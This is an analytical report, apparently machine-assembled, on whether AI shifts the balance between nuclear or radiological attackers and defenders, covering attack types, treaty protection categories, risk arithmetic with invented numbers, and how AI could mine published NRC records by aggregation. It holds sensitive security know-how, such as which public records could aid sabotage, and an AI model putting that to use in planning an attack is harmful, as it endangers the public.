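# Does AI make radiological and nuclear attacks easier than defending against them?

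## Radiological and nuclear attacks and the system that guards against them

Nuclear security is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or radioactive material. Each state runs its own system. The most visible part is physical protection, meaning the guards, barriers, sensors and access controls that keep people away from the material and from vital equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, issues recommendations that shape national rules. The current recommendations date from 2011, and governments are now revising them for the first time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that presses for tighter nuclear security, published *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), which sets out what the revision might change.

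In this report, nuclear material means uranium or plutonium. A few forms of these metals can sustain the chain reaction that causes a nuclear explosion. Radioactive material is anything that gives off ionising radiation, including nuclear material. Most radioactive material, such as the cobalt-60 that hospitals use to treat cancer, cannot produce a nuclear explosion in any quantity, but it can make people ill and a place unusable.

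### Four kinds of attack

The gravest act is the use of an improvised nuclear device, a crude nuclear explosive built by a group other than a state. The group would need highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent the isotope uranium-235) or plutonium that a state has already separated from used reactor fuel. Governments and the operators they license hold this material in weapons programmes and at civil plants and research sites. *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), the chapter on types of attack in a review for the US Department of Defense by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes such a device as unreliable and probably low in yield. It could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people if detonated in a major city. A stolen state weapon could do more damage, but the chapter treats that as highly unlikely.

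Sabotage is deliberate damage to a nuclear facility or transport that could release radiation. The saboteur doesn't need to steal any material, but has to reach equipment that matters to safety, either in person, through an accomplice or through a computer network. In the worst case, the release harms people living nearby, but known cases have been milder. In August 2014 an insider, meaning a person with authorised access, sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) records heavy costs but no release of radioactive material, and investigators never identified the culprit. The same chapter cites a University of Maryland count of more than 80 attacks on nuclear facilities since 1963, most of them by malicious actors rather than protesters. However, an attack on a facility may come nowhere near causing a release,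 and sabotage by knowledgeable insiders has been rare.

The other two acts are radiological attacks, which use radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. One is dispersal, most familiar as the "dirty bomb". The attacker needs a radioactive source, usually material sealed in a capsule. Hospitals, industrial firms, research laboratories and oil-drilling companies hold such sources. According to the National Academies, an attack could contaminate several city blocks, require a long and expensive clean-up, and possibly kill some people. Most of the harm would be economic and psychological. In 1995 the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a small explosive package containing caesium-137 in a Moscow park. The package made the news even though he had chosen to reveal it instead of setting it off.

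Covert exposure also requires a radioactive source from the same holders, but the attacker does not disperse the material. People near the source receive a dose without knowing it. Such an attack would normally harm far fewer people than a nuclear explosion, though individual injuries could be severe. It is particularly hard to detect early. Unless instruments pick up the radiation, the first sign may be patients with unexplained skin damage or radiation sickness.

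The most destructive attacks are also the hardest to carry out. A nuclear device could kill a hundred thousand people, but it requires some of the most closely guarded material in the world. Attacks that use widely held material would do far less damage. A single answer to whether AI helps attackers with "nuclear terrorism" is therefore unlikely to be useful. The National Academies rate the technical barriers to dispersal and exposure attacks as much lower than those to a nuclear device. These attacks require only modest knowledge, so there is less expertise for an AI system to supply.

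### Why material, and not knowledge, is the main obstacle

Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, then at Harvard, gave the standard account of the obstacles to building an improvised nuclear device in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006). Highly enriched uranium and plutonium do not occur in nature in noticeable quantities, and producing either takes an industrial enterprise. Bunn and Wier cited a US Defense Department estimate that producing the material accounts for 90 percent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon, and noted that it took up over 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. They therefore thought it "virtually inconceivable" that a terrorist group could produce its own material.

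That leaves material that a state has already made. A government could hand some over, but Bunn and Wier thought this unlikely because it would risk retaliation if investigators traced the material back. The remaining routes are theft and purchase from a thief. The 90 percent estimate describes a state starting from nothing. A thief skips that part of the work but has to get past physical protection. If that protection holds, the group can't make up for the missing material with skill.

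Bunn and Wier were arguing against sceptics who held that terrorists could not build a nuclear device even with the material in hand. One sceptic, whom they cite as Kamp (1998), pointed to Iraq, which had spent billions and failed. Bunn and Wier replied that Iraq had spent the money on producing the material, so its failure showed little about a group that had stolen it. They added that a state wants safe, reliable and efficient weapons, but a terrorist group could settle for something much worse. Bunn later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building a crude device is not easy, but "not as hard as we would like" (openparliament.ca).

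If the sceptics are right that the work after a theft defeats nearly everyone, expertise is a second barrier, and AI that supplies expertise might lower it. If Bunn and Wier are right, expertise was always a weaker barrier, and AI has less of it to remove. Their view is therefore more alarming about terrorism but less alarming about AI. Both sides agree that no attack can happen without the material.

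Knowledge still matters. Bunn and Wier always wrote of a "capable and well-organized" group, and they conceded that neither al-Qaeda nor Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, appeared to have assembled the capabilities for a bomb, although both had money. Aum Shinrikyo tried to mine uranium and to hire Russian nuclear scientists in the 1990s, and failed at both. According to the National Academies, an attack requires access to material, the capability to use it, and motivation. Capability includes trained people, secrecy and logistics as well as technical understanding, and reading provides only part of that.

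This judgement has changed little since the 1970s. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, wrote that a small group could possibly design a crude device, assuming it had enough fissile material. Nearly half a century later the National Academies found that acquiring the material remains the most significant barrier, and that plenty of information is openly published, though its accuracy is uneven. Both assessments predate today's AI systems, but neither relies on information being scarce, so more or better-organised information does not by itself overturn them.

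The strength of the barrier depends on how much material exists and how well its owners guard it. In 2006 Bunn and Wier put world stocks of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium at more than 2,300 tonnes, held in hundreds of buildings in over forty countries, under security ranging "from excellent to appalling". States had by then confirmed eighteen seizures of stolen material to the IAEA, but nobody could know how many thefts had gone unnoticed. Fewer countries now hold weapons-usable material. NTI counts 22, though the two counts may use different cut-offs. It credits part of the progress to a pledge by more than twenty governments to reduce civilian use of highly enriched uranium. Two of them, Nigeria and Poland, have since given up their stocks entirely, which leaves none there to steal, however much a thief knows.

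### How states decide what to guard, and how heavily

The main international treaty in this field is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980. It sorts nuclear material into three categories. Category I, the most strictly guarded, covers material of a kind and quantity that someone could use in a nuclear device. For material that has not been through a reactor, the thresholds are 2 kilograms of plutonium, 2 kilograms of uranium-233 (a rarer fissile isotope), or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. These thresholds set the level of protection and are not estimates of how much material a device requires.

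The treaty's annexes, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reproduces, also set minimum protection for material in storage during international transport:

| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 (enriched to 20% or more) | Minimum protection in storage during transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | As for Category II, plus access only for people of established trustworthiness, and guards in close contact with response forces |
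| II | Between 500 g and 2 kg | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | Constant surveillance, a physical barrier and a limited number of controlled entry points |
| III | Over 15 g, up to 500 g | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg | An area with controlled access |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same thresholds in its export and import rules, in *Appendix M to Part 110* (1978).

In 2005 the treaty's members adopted an amendment that extended its coverage beyond nuclear material in international transport to nuclear facilities and domestic material. The amendment has been in force since 2016. The official text, in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2023), contains twelve principles, two of which explain most of how protection works in practice.

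Under the graded approach, a state sets the strength of protection according to the current threat, how attractive the material is to a thief, the nature of the material, and the possible consequences of theft or sabotage. Defence in depth means "several layers and methods of protection" that an attacker must overcome or get around, one after another. The layers should be of different kinds, with structural and technical measures alongside personnel and organisational ones. Suppose, for example, that each of three layers stops nine attempts in ten and that the layers fail independently. One attempt in a thousand then gets through. If a dishonest employee can pass two of the layers with a badge, that person's chance of getting through rises to one in ten. Three fences of the same kind may protect little better than one, which is why the principle includes checks on people.

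A store of weapons material, a power reactor and a hospital show what the two principles produce together.

Theft is the greatest concern at a civil store holding Category I material, because it could lead to a nuclear explosion. The state gives these stores its heaviest protection, with vetted staff, accounting for the material, armed guards backed by outside forces, and nested areas with barriers and controls at each boundary. Rules requiring two or three people to be present for sensitive tasks guard against insiders. Together, these measures must detect intruders and delay them long enough for a response. They must be able to do this against the design basis threat, which is the attacker the state has defined and requires its facilities to be able to defeat.

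A power reactor usually runs on low-enriched uranium. Its fresh fuel falls in Category III, and its used fuel, which is massive and intensely radioactive, falls in Category II. Moderate protection would be enough against theft, but the graded approach also covers sabotage, which could have severe consequences. Operators therefore build the inner, most strictly controlled layers around the equipment that keeps the reactor safe, rather than around the nuclear material as in a Category I store.

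A hospital's cancer-treatment source falls outside the treaty because cobalt and caesium are not legally nuclear material. Separate IAEA guides cover such sources. The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* ranks them in five categories by risk, so that regulators can apply stricter controls to the more dangerous ones. Protection is deliberately lighter than at a weapons-material store, because even top-category sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion and patients and staff have to come and go. This grading is sensible, but it leaves hospital and industrial sources with fewer layers of protection.

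The treaty also leaves a large gap because it does not apply to material that states use or keep for military purposes, or to the facilities containing it. The preamble records an understanding that such material is and will be stringently protected, but outsiders have little means of checking this. The treaty also does not govern what armed forces do in war, so Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine falls under a different body of law. NTI now argues that security planners can no longer plan only for non-state attackers.

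Under another of the principles, states should set rules to keep confidential any information that could compromise physical protection if it leaked. The system's designers never assumed that barriers could provide all the protection, or that an attacker's knowledge of them was harmless.

### How serious the threat is, and where it is heading

*Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the full report of the National Academies committee, opens by saying that American efforts overall are not keeping pace with the threat and that the risk of a terrorist nuclear attack on US soil "has not diminished". Its chapter on new dynamics rates the probability of nuclear terrorism as low, but a rare event can still be a large risk if its consequences are enormous. The committee attributes the low probability partly to existing security programmes and to the difficulty of building a device. It thinks the number and variety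 of groups with a motive are probably growing, and worries that success has led to complacency while national security agencies shift their attention to Russia and China.

NTI's *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, published a year later, is more pessimistic. Scott Roecker, who runs NTI's work on nuclear materials, writes that attention to nuclear security is at its lowest point in decades. He reports that NTI's index shows conditions deteriorating for the first time in the countries with the most material and facilities to protect. Scores fell because of growing stocks of separated plutonium, less openness between states, and more violence and instability. The assessment names five drivers of the threat: renewed interest among extremist groups, more sophisticated attacks, closer ties between states and armed groups, the spread of nuclear energy, and AI.

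These judgements deserve weight, but less than if they were independent, because Roecker sat on the National Academies committee and another NTI expert advised it as a consultant. The evidence for rising motivation is mostly individual cases, such as the Atomwaffen Division, a now-disbanded American group that wanted to hasten the collapse of society and was interested in nuclear weapons. NTI's index measures security conditions, not attempted thefts. The evidence therefore supports the claim that defences and attention are slipping better than any claim that attacks have become more frequent.

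The AI in the fifth driver is mainly the large language model, a program that learns to interpret and produce language from vast amounts of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, so that it can work through a task with many steps under little supervision.

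The main worry about AI in the National Academies chapter on types of attack is disinformation that spreads panic after an incident or turns people against life-saving advice. Roecker covers a wider range of threats, including AI-guided drones, propaganda aimed at plant operators and attacks on digital safety systems, but also sees great potential for AI in protecting facilities. Only one sentence raises the possibility that AI could speed up learning how to build an improvised nuclear device, and it cites no example or test. Even if that sentence is right, AI would help with the part of the task that Bunn and Wier considered the smaller obstacle, and the group would still lack nuclear material.

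## What it would mean for AI to favour the attacker

Roecker's warning that AI could speed up learning about an improvised nuclear device is a claim about uplift, meaning what a person can do with AI beyond what they could do without it. A chatbot gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same explanation just as quickly in a library. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how people perform a task with and without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on the most capable AI systems, gives internet access without AI as an example of a suitable baseline.

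Uplift describes how much AI helps one side. The offence-defence balance compares how easily attackers succeed with how much effort defenders need to stop them. AI can help attackers a good deal without shifting this balance if it helps defenders as much.

The claim that AI favours nuclear terrorists could mean several things. The weakest version is that AI helps attackers at all, which is almost certainly true, but maps and telephones help them too. A stronger version is that AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders. The strongest is that attacks become likely to succeed. If AI raised an attacker's chance of success from one in a million to four in a million and did not help the defender, the balance would shift towards the attacker, but the attack would still almost certainly fail. Conversely, a store with poor locks may be easy to rob even if AI has helped its guards more than it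 has helped thieves.

### The argument and how to test it

The case for a shift towards attack has three premises:

1. AI cheaply supplies information and planning that attackers lacked.
2. That lack was a real obstacle.
3. Defence rests on physical measures, which AI improves less.

Therefore AI shifts the balance towards attack.

To test whether AI supplies the planning that attackers lack, researchers would compare people who have AI with people who have a search engine, the published literature and plenty of time. A large gap on realistic tasks would support the premise, but plans that look competent and contain errors a novice can't spot would count against it. High scores on science exams are weaker evidence, because they don't show what a group could do with a model's answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises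 AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the resulting risk. Direct trials are also hard to run. Bengio and colleagues explain that research on weapons tasks may breach security laws or treaties, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Their chapter on weapons covers only biology and chemistry, where they call the evidence of real-world uplift mixed.

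Past cases can partly show whether ignorance was a real obstacle. The best evidence that it was would be groups that had material and people but failed because they didn't know what to do. Groups that never obtained material are evidence against it. The evidence from Aum Shinrikyo is mixed. Its failure to mine uranium suggests that material was the obstacle, but its failure to hire Russian scientists suggests that it also wanted expertise it couldn't get. For attacks with radioactive sources, the National Academies judged that only modest knowledge is necessary, which counts directly against ignorance being a real obstacle.

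The claim about physical defence needs evidence from working sites. It would be stronger if intruders and dishonest staff did about as well after operators installed AI as before, and weaker if AI helped operators notice them sooner, or find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploited them. The speed of adoption also matters. Bengio and colleagues report that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools for cybersecurity because there are no standard methods for assuring their quality, while attackers can use whatever works. Nuclear operators probably find this especially difficult because they answer to a regulator.

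However, if AI does little to improve vaults, barriers and guards because they are physical, an attacker with a better plan still has to get past them. Better planning shifts the balance much more if it also helps the attacker do so.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack succeeds only if four steps all succeed: planning, assembling people and means, defeating the protection, and using the material. The numbers below are invented to show how the steps combine, and they don't estimate any real risk.

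| Case | Planning | People and means | Defeating protection | Use | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong protection, no AI | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.00018 |
| Strong protection, AI improves planning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.00072 |
| Strong protection, better planning also helps defeat it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.00216 |
| Weak protection, no AI | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.009 |
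| Weak protection, AI improves planning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.036 |

With strong protection, AI that raises planning from 0.2 to 0.8 makes success four times as likely, but an attacker would still need about 1,400 attempts per success on average. With weak protection, as for a lightly guarded radioactive source, success also becomes four times as likely, but its chance rises by 0.027 instead of 0.00054, which is fifty times as much. A headline that AI "quadruples" the chance of a successful attack would be correct in both cases but would omit the size of the increase, which matters more than the ratio.

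The comparison may overstate how much AI helps in the case of the source. If such an attack needs only modest knowledge, the chance of planning it successfully may already be 0.7 without AI. Raising that to 0.8 increases the overall chance from 0.0315 to 0.036. This is an increase of only a seventh, but in absolute terms it is still about eight times the gain against strong protection.

The table also shows that the protection step has more room for improvement than planning. Perfect planning could multiply the chance of success by at most five, since 0.2 can rise no further than 1. The protection step starts at 0.01, so it could in principle rise a hundredfold, and even a small absolute change has a large effect. If better planning also raises that step from 0.01 to 0.03, the total gain is twelvefold instead of fourfold, although the defenders still win 97 encounters out of 100.

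This dependence between steps is central to the disagreement about AI. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. But it is wrong to raise the probability for planning and assume that the others stay the same. Barrett and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when modelling cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Where they set the success of early steps such as reconnaissance at 100 percent, they could represent AI's help with those steps only by raising the chances of success in later ones. They also acknowledge that treating each step as either a success or a failure is a strong assumption. Plans vary in quality, and that quality affects the chances of success in later steps.

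How much AI helps someone attack a nuclear site depends on what the site's protection relies on. If the site is secure partly because outsiders don't understand it, better information weakens that protection. If the state wrote its design basis threat around a well-informed attacker and the site can defeat that attacker in practice, the defenders have already allowed for what AI supplies, and the site's measured protection hardly changes.

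Dependence between the steps can also work against the attacker. Difficult planning may have screened out groups that were weak in other ways. If AI helps these groups get past planning, the average group that reaches the later steps will be less capable. Suppose the chance of succeeding at planning rises to 0.8, but the chance of assembling people and means falls to 0.1 because the new entrants are amateurs. The overall chance of success against strong protection is then 0.00024, only a third higher than without AI.

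### How many people try

Risk also depends on the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues estimate risk from the number of actors, how many attempts each makes a year, the chance an attempt succeeds and the harm that follows. They estimate these quantities for attackers with little or no AI and for attackers with AI, and treat the difference as uplift.

If n attempts each succeed independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the invented numbers, the chance over ten attempts against strong protection is 0.18 percent without AI and 0.72 percent with better planning. Against weak protection, it is about 9 percent without AI and 31 percent with better planning. AI may also raise n. Barrett and colleagues note that help with planning could increase both the number of capable actors and the attempts each completes in a year. If planning improves and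 attempts against strong protection rise from ten to fifty, the chance of at least one success reaches about 3.5 percent, roughly twenty times the figure for ten attempts without AI. The formula probably exaggerates the effect of many attempts, because a failed theft tends to expose the group and prompt tighter security elsewhere.

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) applied the same kind of arithmetic to terrorist use of a nuclear explosive. In his example, two capable groups each have a 30 percent chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon or material. An attempt to acquire one succeeds 20 percent of the time, averaged over theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, black-market purchase and a gift from a state. A group that succeeds then has a 40 percent chance of producing a working device and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. Each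 attempt therefore has about a 5.6 percent chance of ending in a detonation, and the chance of at least one detonation over ten years is 29 percent.

Expertise matters much more with Bunn's figures than in the invented example with strong protection. Suppose AI doubled the chance of producing a device from 40 to 80 percent, a change that Bunn did not consider. The ten-year probability of an attack would rise from 29 to about 51 percent. The rise is this large because Bunn's figures assume that one acquisition attempt in five succeeds. If security held that figure to one in a thousand, the same doubling would raise the ten-year probability from under 0.2 percent to a little over 0.3 percent. People who disagree about how much AI adds to the risk may therefore be disagreeing about how well states guard their material.

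Bunn adds that groups choose when and where to act. They are more likely to try when they think they can succeed, and the places with the weakest security account for most of the risk of theft. AI could therefore lead to more attempts by making groups more confident, even if that confidence were misplaced.

This arithmetic cannot establish the actual risk. Bunn cites estimates of the probability of a nuclear attack on a major city within a decade that range from 1 to 50 percent, and *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, an article in the *European Journal of International Security*, puts the spread among estimates at up to nine orders of magnitude. It argues that numerical likelihoods are misleading here and that models are better used to find out where people disagree. The four-step example is useful for this because it exposes disagreement over the protection step and over whether planning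 can change it.

### How the balance changes when both sides improve

So far AI has helped only the attacker. Glaser and Kaufmann's classic definition of the offense-defense balance, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, includes both sides by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) extended the definition beyond conquest and argued that a balance exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They also showed that the balance can change when both sides increase their efforts by the same proportion.

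In their model of software flaws, more effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, once few gaps remain. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker is left with an average of A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. If the system has ten flaws and each side finds two, that average is 1.6. If each finds five, it rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero.

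Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern where full coverage of a point stops an attack there and the defender can eventually cover every point. They don't expect it in missile defence, for instance, where they think growth on both sides probably keeps favouring the attacker, because interceptors miss and a defender can't deploy enough of them to make up for the misses.

They left terrorism for future work, so any application to nuclear security is an extrapolation. Stores of Category I material fit the pattern fairly well, because states know where their stores are and could in principle protect every one to a high standard or empty it. Radioactive sources fit it badly, because so many hospitals and firms hold them that gaps in security will probably persist. In both cases, defenders are also at a disadvantage compared with software companies, which can often send out a repair at little cost.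 An operator who finds a weakness in a building may need money, approval and months of construction to fix it. AI could help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses faster without speeding up the repairs.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, think attackers often have the easier task, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending against everything. One of their examples is the deepfake, a fabricated recording or image. The example transfers poorly to nuclear theft, because software can produce a deepfake from start to finish but can't carry a heavy container out of a vault. They also stress that the same AI system can favour offence in one field and defence in another, depending on six factors: the system's raw capability, who has access to it, how easily users can adapt it,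 how developers release it, what safeguards limit it, and the social and technical setting. In nuclear security the setting may matter more than the other five factors, because it includes the guards and the material.

Access to AI is likely to keep widening. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image-recognition system that cost over $1,000 to train to a given accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such falling costs justify the word "cheaply" in the argument's opening premise. They make a given capability available to more people, but they also let the richest developers stay ahead. Those developers could use their lead to build defences before the capability spreads, though this would protect a nuclear site only to the extent that AI can improve the site's protection.

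Cybersecurity has produced the fullest debate on the balance between attack and defence. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and found the field too varied for a single answer. Lohn thinks it more useful to ask whether AI shifts the balance than which side is ahead. Two of the arguments, that attackers need only one success and that they must penetrate every defence, seem to conflict, but both apply to nuclear theft. A thief can choose among many sites but must then pass every layer of defence at the one chosen, and AI that helps with the choice does not remove those layers. Lohn also warns that cyber conflict differs from other kinds because it is entirely digital, which is a reason not to assume that its results apply to guards and vaults.

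### Concealment against detection

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a model closer to the subject, although it concerns states that secretly develop nuclear weapons, not terrorist groups. Their Relative Advantage Index is the state's ability to conceal a programme minus the world's ability to detect it:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

In the model, concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index begins at −30, which favours the detectors. AI and other technologies then raise concealment along an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120, because better designs don't remove limits of material and physics. Detection rises in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments have tended to improve it in bursts after a crisis. Detection is almost certain when the index is well below zero, but the chance of it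 falls to a floor of 10 percent when the index is well above zero.

The calculation uses an assumed rate of 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every twenty years. Once concealment is clearly ahead of detection, nine attempts in ten go undetected, so each further year adds about 0.045 undetected attempts. The result therefore depends mostly on when concealment overtakes detection. If concealment initially doubles about every three years, this happens after a little over six years, and the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years is 16 percent. The chance rises to 23 percent if concealment initially doubles every 25 months, and to 33 percent if it doubles every seven months.

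Allison and Herzog then assume that attempts increase with opportunity. Once concealment is far enough ahead of detection, the rate of attempts can rise to four times its starting level. In the fastest scenario, this raises the ten-year chance from 33 to 76 percent, a bigger effect than faster AI has alone. An early programme of large detection upgrades nearly eliminates the risk in the slowest scenario, but still leaves a 59 percent chance in the fastest scenario when attempts increase with opportunity.

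They call the index a heuristic rather than a prediction, and its inputs are judgements. They also discuss Montgomery, a sceptic who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they have in the past. They reply that general-purpose AI is already so widespread that states probably have people who can use it. That is plausible for a government with laboratories and engineers, but less so for a small group in hiding.

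Some of the reasoning carries over to terrorism. The gap between attacker and defender is what matters, so evidence about AI's help to one side can't settle the question. Defences that improve only after a crisis can fall behind a technology that improves every few months. Would-be attackers may also make more attempts when they believe their odds have improved. The percentages don't carry over, because a state can make its own nuclear material or already has it, and its main problem is avoiding detection. A terrorist group has to take the material from someone else, and the index doesn't account for the guards protecting it.

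## What AI can draw from published nuclear facility documents

The claim that AI easily gives attackers information they lacked is strongest for the documents that regulators publish about nuclear sites. The NRC, which licenses American civilian reactors and many other users of nuclear and radioactive material, runs a public database called ADAMS. According to the NRC's *ADAMS Public Documents* page, the database holds more than 3 million full-text documents released since November 1999 and grows by several hundred each day. Nobody could read all of them, but an AI system can search the whole collection and explain the technical parts to someone with no training.

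### Why regulators publish so much

American law gives the public a right to take part in the licensing and oversight of reactors. Luis Reyes, then the NRC's senior staff official, argued in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (2004) that people can take part meaningfully only if they have information about how a plant is designed and run. For example, someone who wants to challenge a licence renewal at a hearing needs to see the operator's application. The application for Diablo Canyon in California ran to about 3,000 pages, and environmental reviews and legal proceedings add many more pages.

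The Freedom of Information Act also requires the NRC to publish its rulings, policies and staff manuals, along with any released record that people are likely to request again. For years, the agency published much more than the law required. Cyr and Reyes (2005) acknowledged in *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* that before September 2001 the NRC automatically put much of its information online without consistently checking whether a terrorist could use it.

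Some information that could help an attacker also protects the public. The task force gave the example of evacuation routes. A terrorist might find them useful, but an emergency plan may fail if residents don't know the way out.

### What the NRC withholds

The NRC's *Information Security* page divides protected information into three classes. The second is called Safeguards Information, where "safeguards" means the protection of nuclear sites and material, not limits on AI models.

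| Class | What it covers | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Information that would help someone make or use nuclear weapons, or whose release would damage national security | People with a security clearance who need it for their work |
| Safeguards Information | Detailed physical protection of reactors, used-fuel shipments and certain other material | People who need it for their work and pass background checks, with no clearance required |
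| Sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information | A wide range, from trade secrets and personal data to security-related information outside the other two classes | Generally not the public |

Most of what the NRC publishes about a reactor describes how the plant is built and run. The plans for guarding it are normally Safeguards Information. The NRC (2004) stated in a letter to Congressman Edward Markey that it had never permitted classified or Safeguards Information in ADAMS, its document database. An AI system that searches ADAMS should therefore find engineering and licensing records but no guard plans.

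The NRC has long classified some security information about fuel plants that hold strategic quantities of nuclear material. The public record is therefore probably much more useful to someone planning to sabotage a reactor than to someone who wants to steal material for an improvised nuclear device.

### The withdrawals of 2001 and 2004

The NRC has twice taken records offline because it feared that terrorists would use them. On 10 October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, it shut down its public website. Staff reviewed thousands of documents, mostly about power reactors and certain fuel plants, and decided to keep some offline. Route Fifty's *NRC yanks online docket amid terror concerns* (2004) reports that the NRC removed more than 1,000.

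The second withdrawal began on 25 October 2004, when the NRC (2004) announced that it was suspending ADAMS itself. This time the agency was concerned about documents on research reactors and on companies and institutions licensed to hold radioactive materials. CBS News' *NRC Cleans Up Web Act* traces the shutdown to an NBC report on information about materials used in medicine and industry. Web access to the library returned on 4 February 2005, according to the NRC (2005), though the agency had restored some categories earlier.

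The first review had focused on the most heavily protected sites. Reyes pointed out that keeping engineering information private may matter more where a licensee has a less extensive security programme, because the engineered barriers may also be the main security feature. By that reasoning, records about lightly guarded material deserved attention at least as early as records about reactors.

The test for withholding information also became stricter. In 2002, NRC staff were to withhold information that would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". In May 2004 the commissioners changed this to information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful", and in November they approved detailed guidance for reactors (Vietti-Cook, 2004, *Staff Requirements*). An NRC spokesman gave an even broader version in Nextgov's *National security concerns at issue* (2004), describing the standard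 as withholding anything that could "conceivably" be useful. Almost any fact about a building could conceivably help someone attack it, so a rule worded that way would leave little to publish.

The same article quotes David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, who said that embarrassment among officials, not any threat, led to the 2004 shutdown. Before September 2001, members of his group had warned the NRC several times about sensitive documents online, and officials usually agreed and removed them, so outsiders with access to the records were doing some of the agency's security screening. By April 2006 the NRC was moving back towards disclosure. EHS Today's *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* (2006) reports that the agency decided to publish more about its security reviews of power plants.

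### How harmless facts combine

Screeners normally judge one document at a time, so they can miss a sensitive conclusion that someone could draw by combining separately harmless facts. Such combining is called aggregation, or the mosaic effect.

Suppose a chocolate maker wants to keep its next product secret. A rival thinks there are 20 plausible flavours, 12 possible launch months and five factories that could make it, which gives 1,200 possibilities. Import records show purchases that fit only two of the flavours. A council notice allowing extra lorries points to one factory. A packaging supplier's newsletter mentions a rush order that narrows the launch to three months. Alone, the import records would leave 120 possibilities, the notice would leave 240 and the newsletter would leave 300. Together, they leave six. None of the three publishers revealed a secret, and none had reason to know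 what the others would print.

Courts have accepted this reasoning. Cyr and Reyes cite a 1980 case in which the US Customs Service withheld figures on sales between a company and its subsidiary, because a reader could have combined them with other available data to work out production costs. But they understood that agencies across the government use the argument sparingly and don't usually apply it to facts that anyone can already find online, since withholding those would achieve nothing.

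The NRC (2014) updated its rules on Safeguards Information partly to clarify that unprotected items can become protected when someone combines them. However, the rule applies to items combined "in one document", not to items a reader collects from many documents, which is where AI has an advantage. Three million documents form about 4.5 trillion pairs, and a conclusion may depend on more than two documents. Very few of those combinations will reveal anything sensitive, but human reviewers have no practical way to find the ones that do.

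The task force also relied on what lawyers call practical obscurity. It did not count once-public information as publicly available if it had become hard to find, for example in an obscure journal. That made sense when finding it took days in a library. If a scanned copy exists online, AI can make the search quick, so some facts that officials consider out of reach may no longer be.

### Machine reading is already routine

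Atomic Canyon, an American start-up, has trained a family of AI models called FERMI on the NRC's roughly 53 million pages of records. A person who read one page every two minutes for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 900 years to read them all. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* describes how the company trained the models on the laboratory's supercomputer. The company's allocation was 20,000 hours of processor time, which a machine with more than 37,000 such processors could supply in about half an hour.

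FERMI models are used to search text, not write it. They convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software converts the user's question in the same way and retrieves the closest passages, even if their wording differs from the question's. A large language model can then compose an answer from those passages. Atomic Canyon's head of engineering stresses that retrieval matters most, because a language model given the wrong passages tends to make things up.

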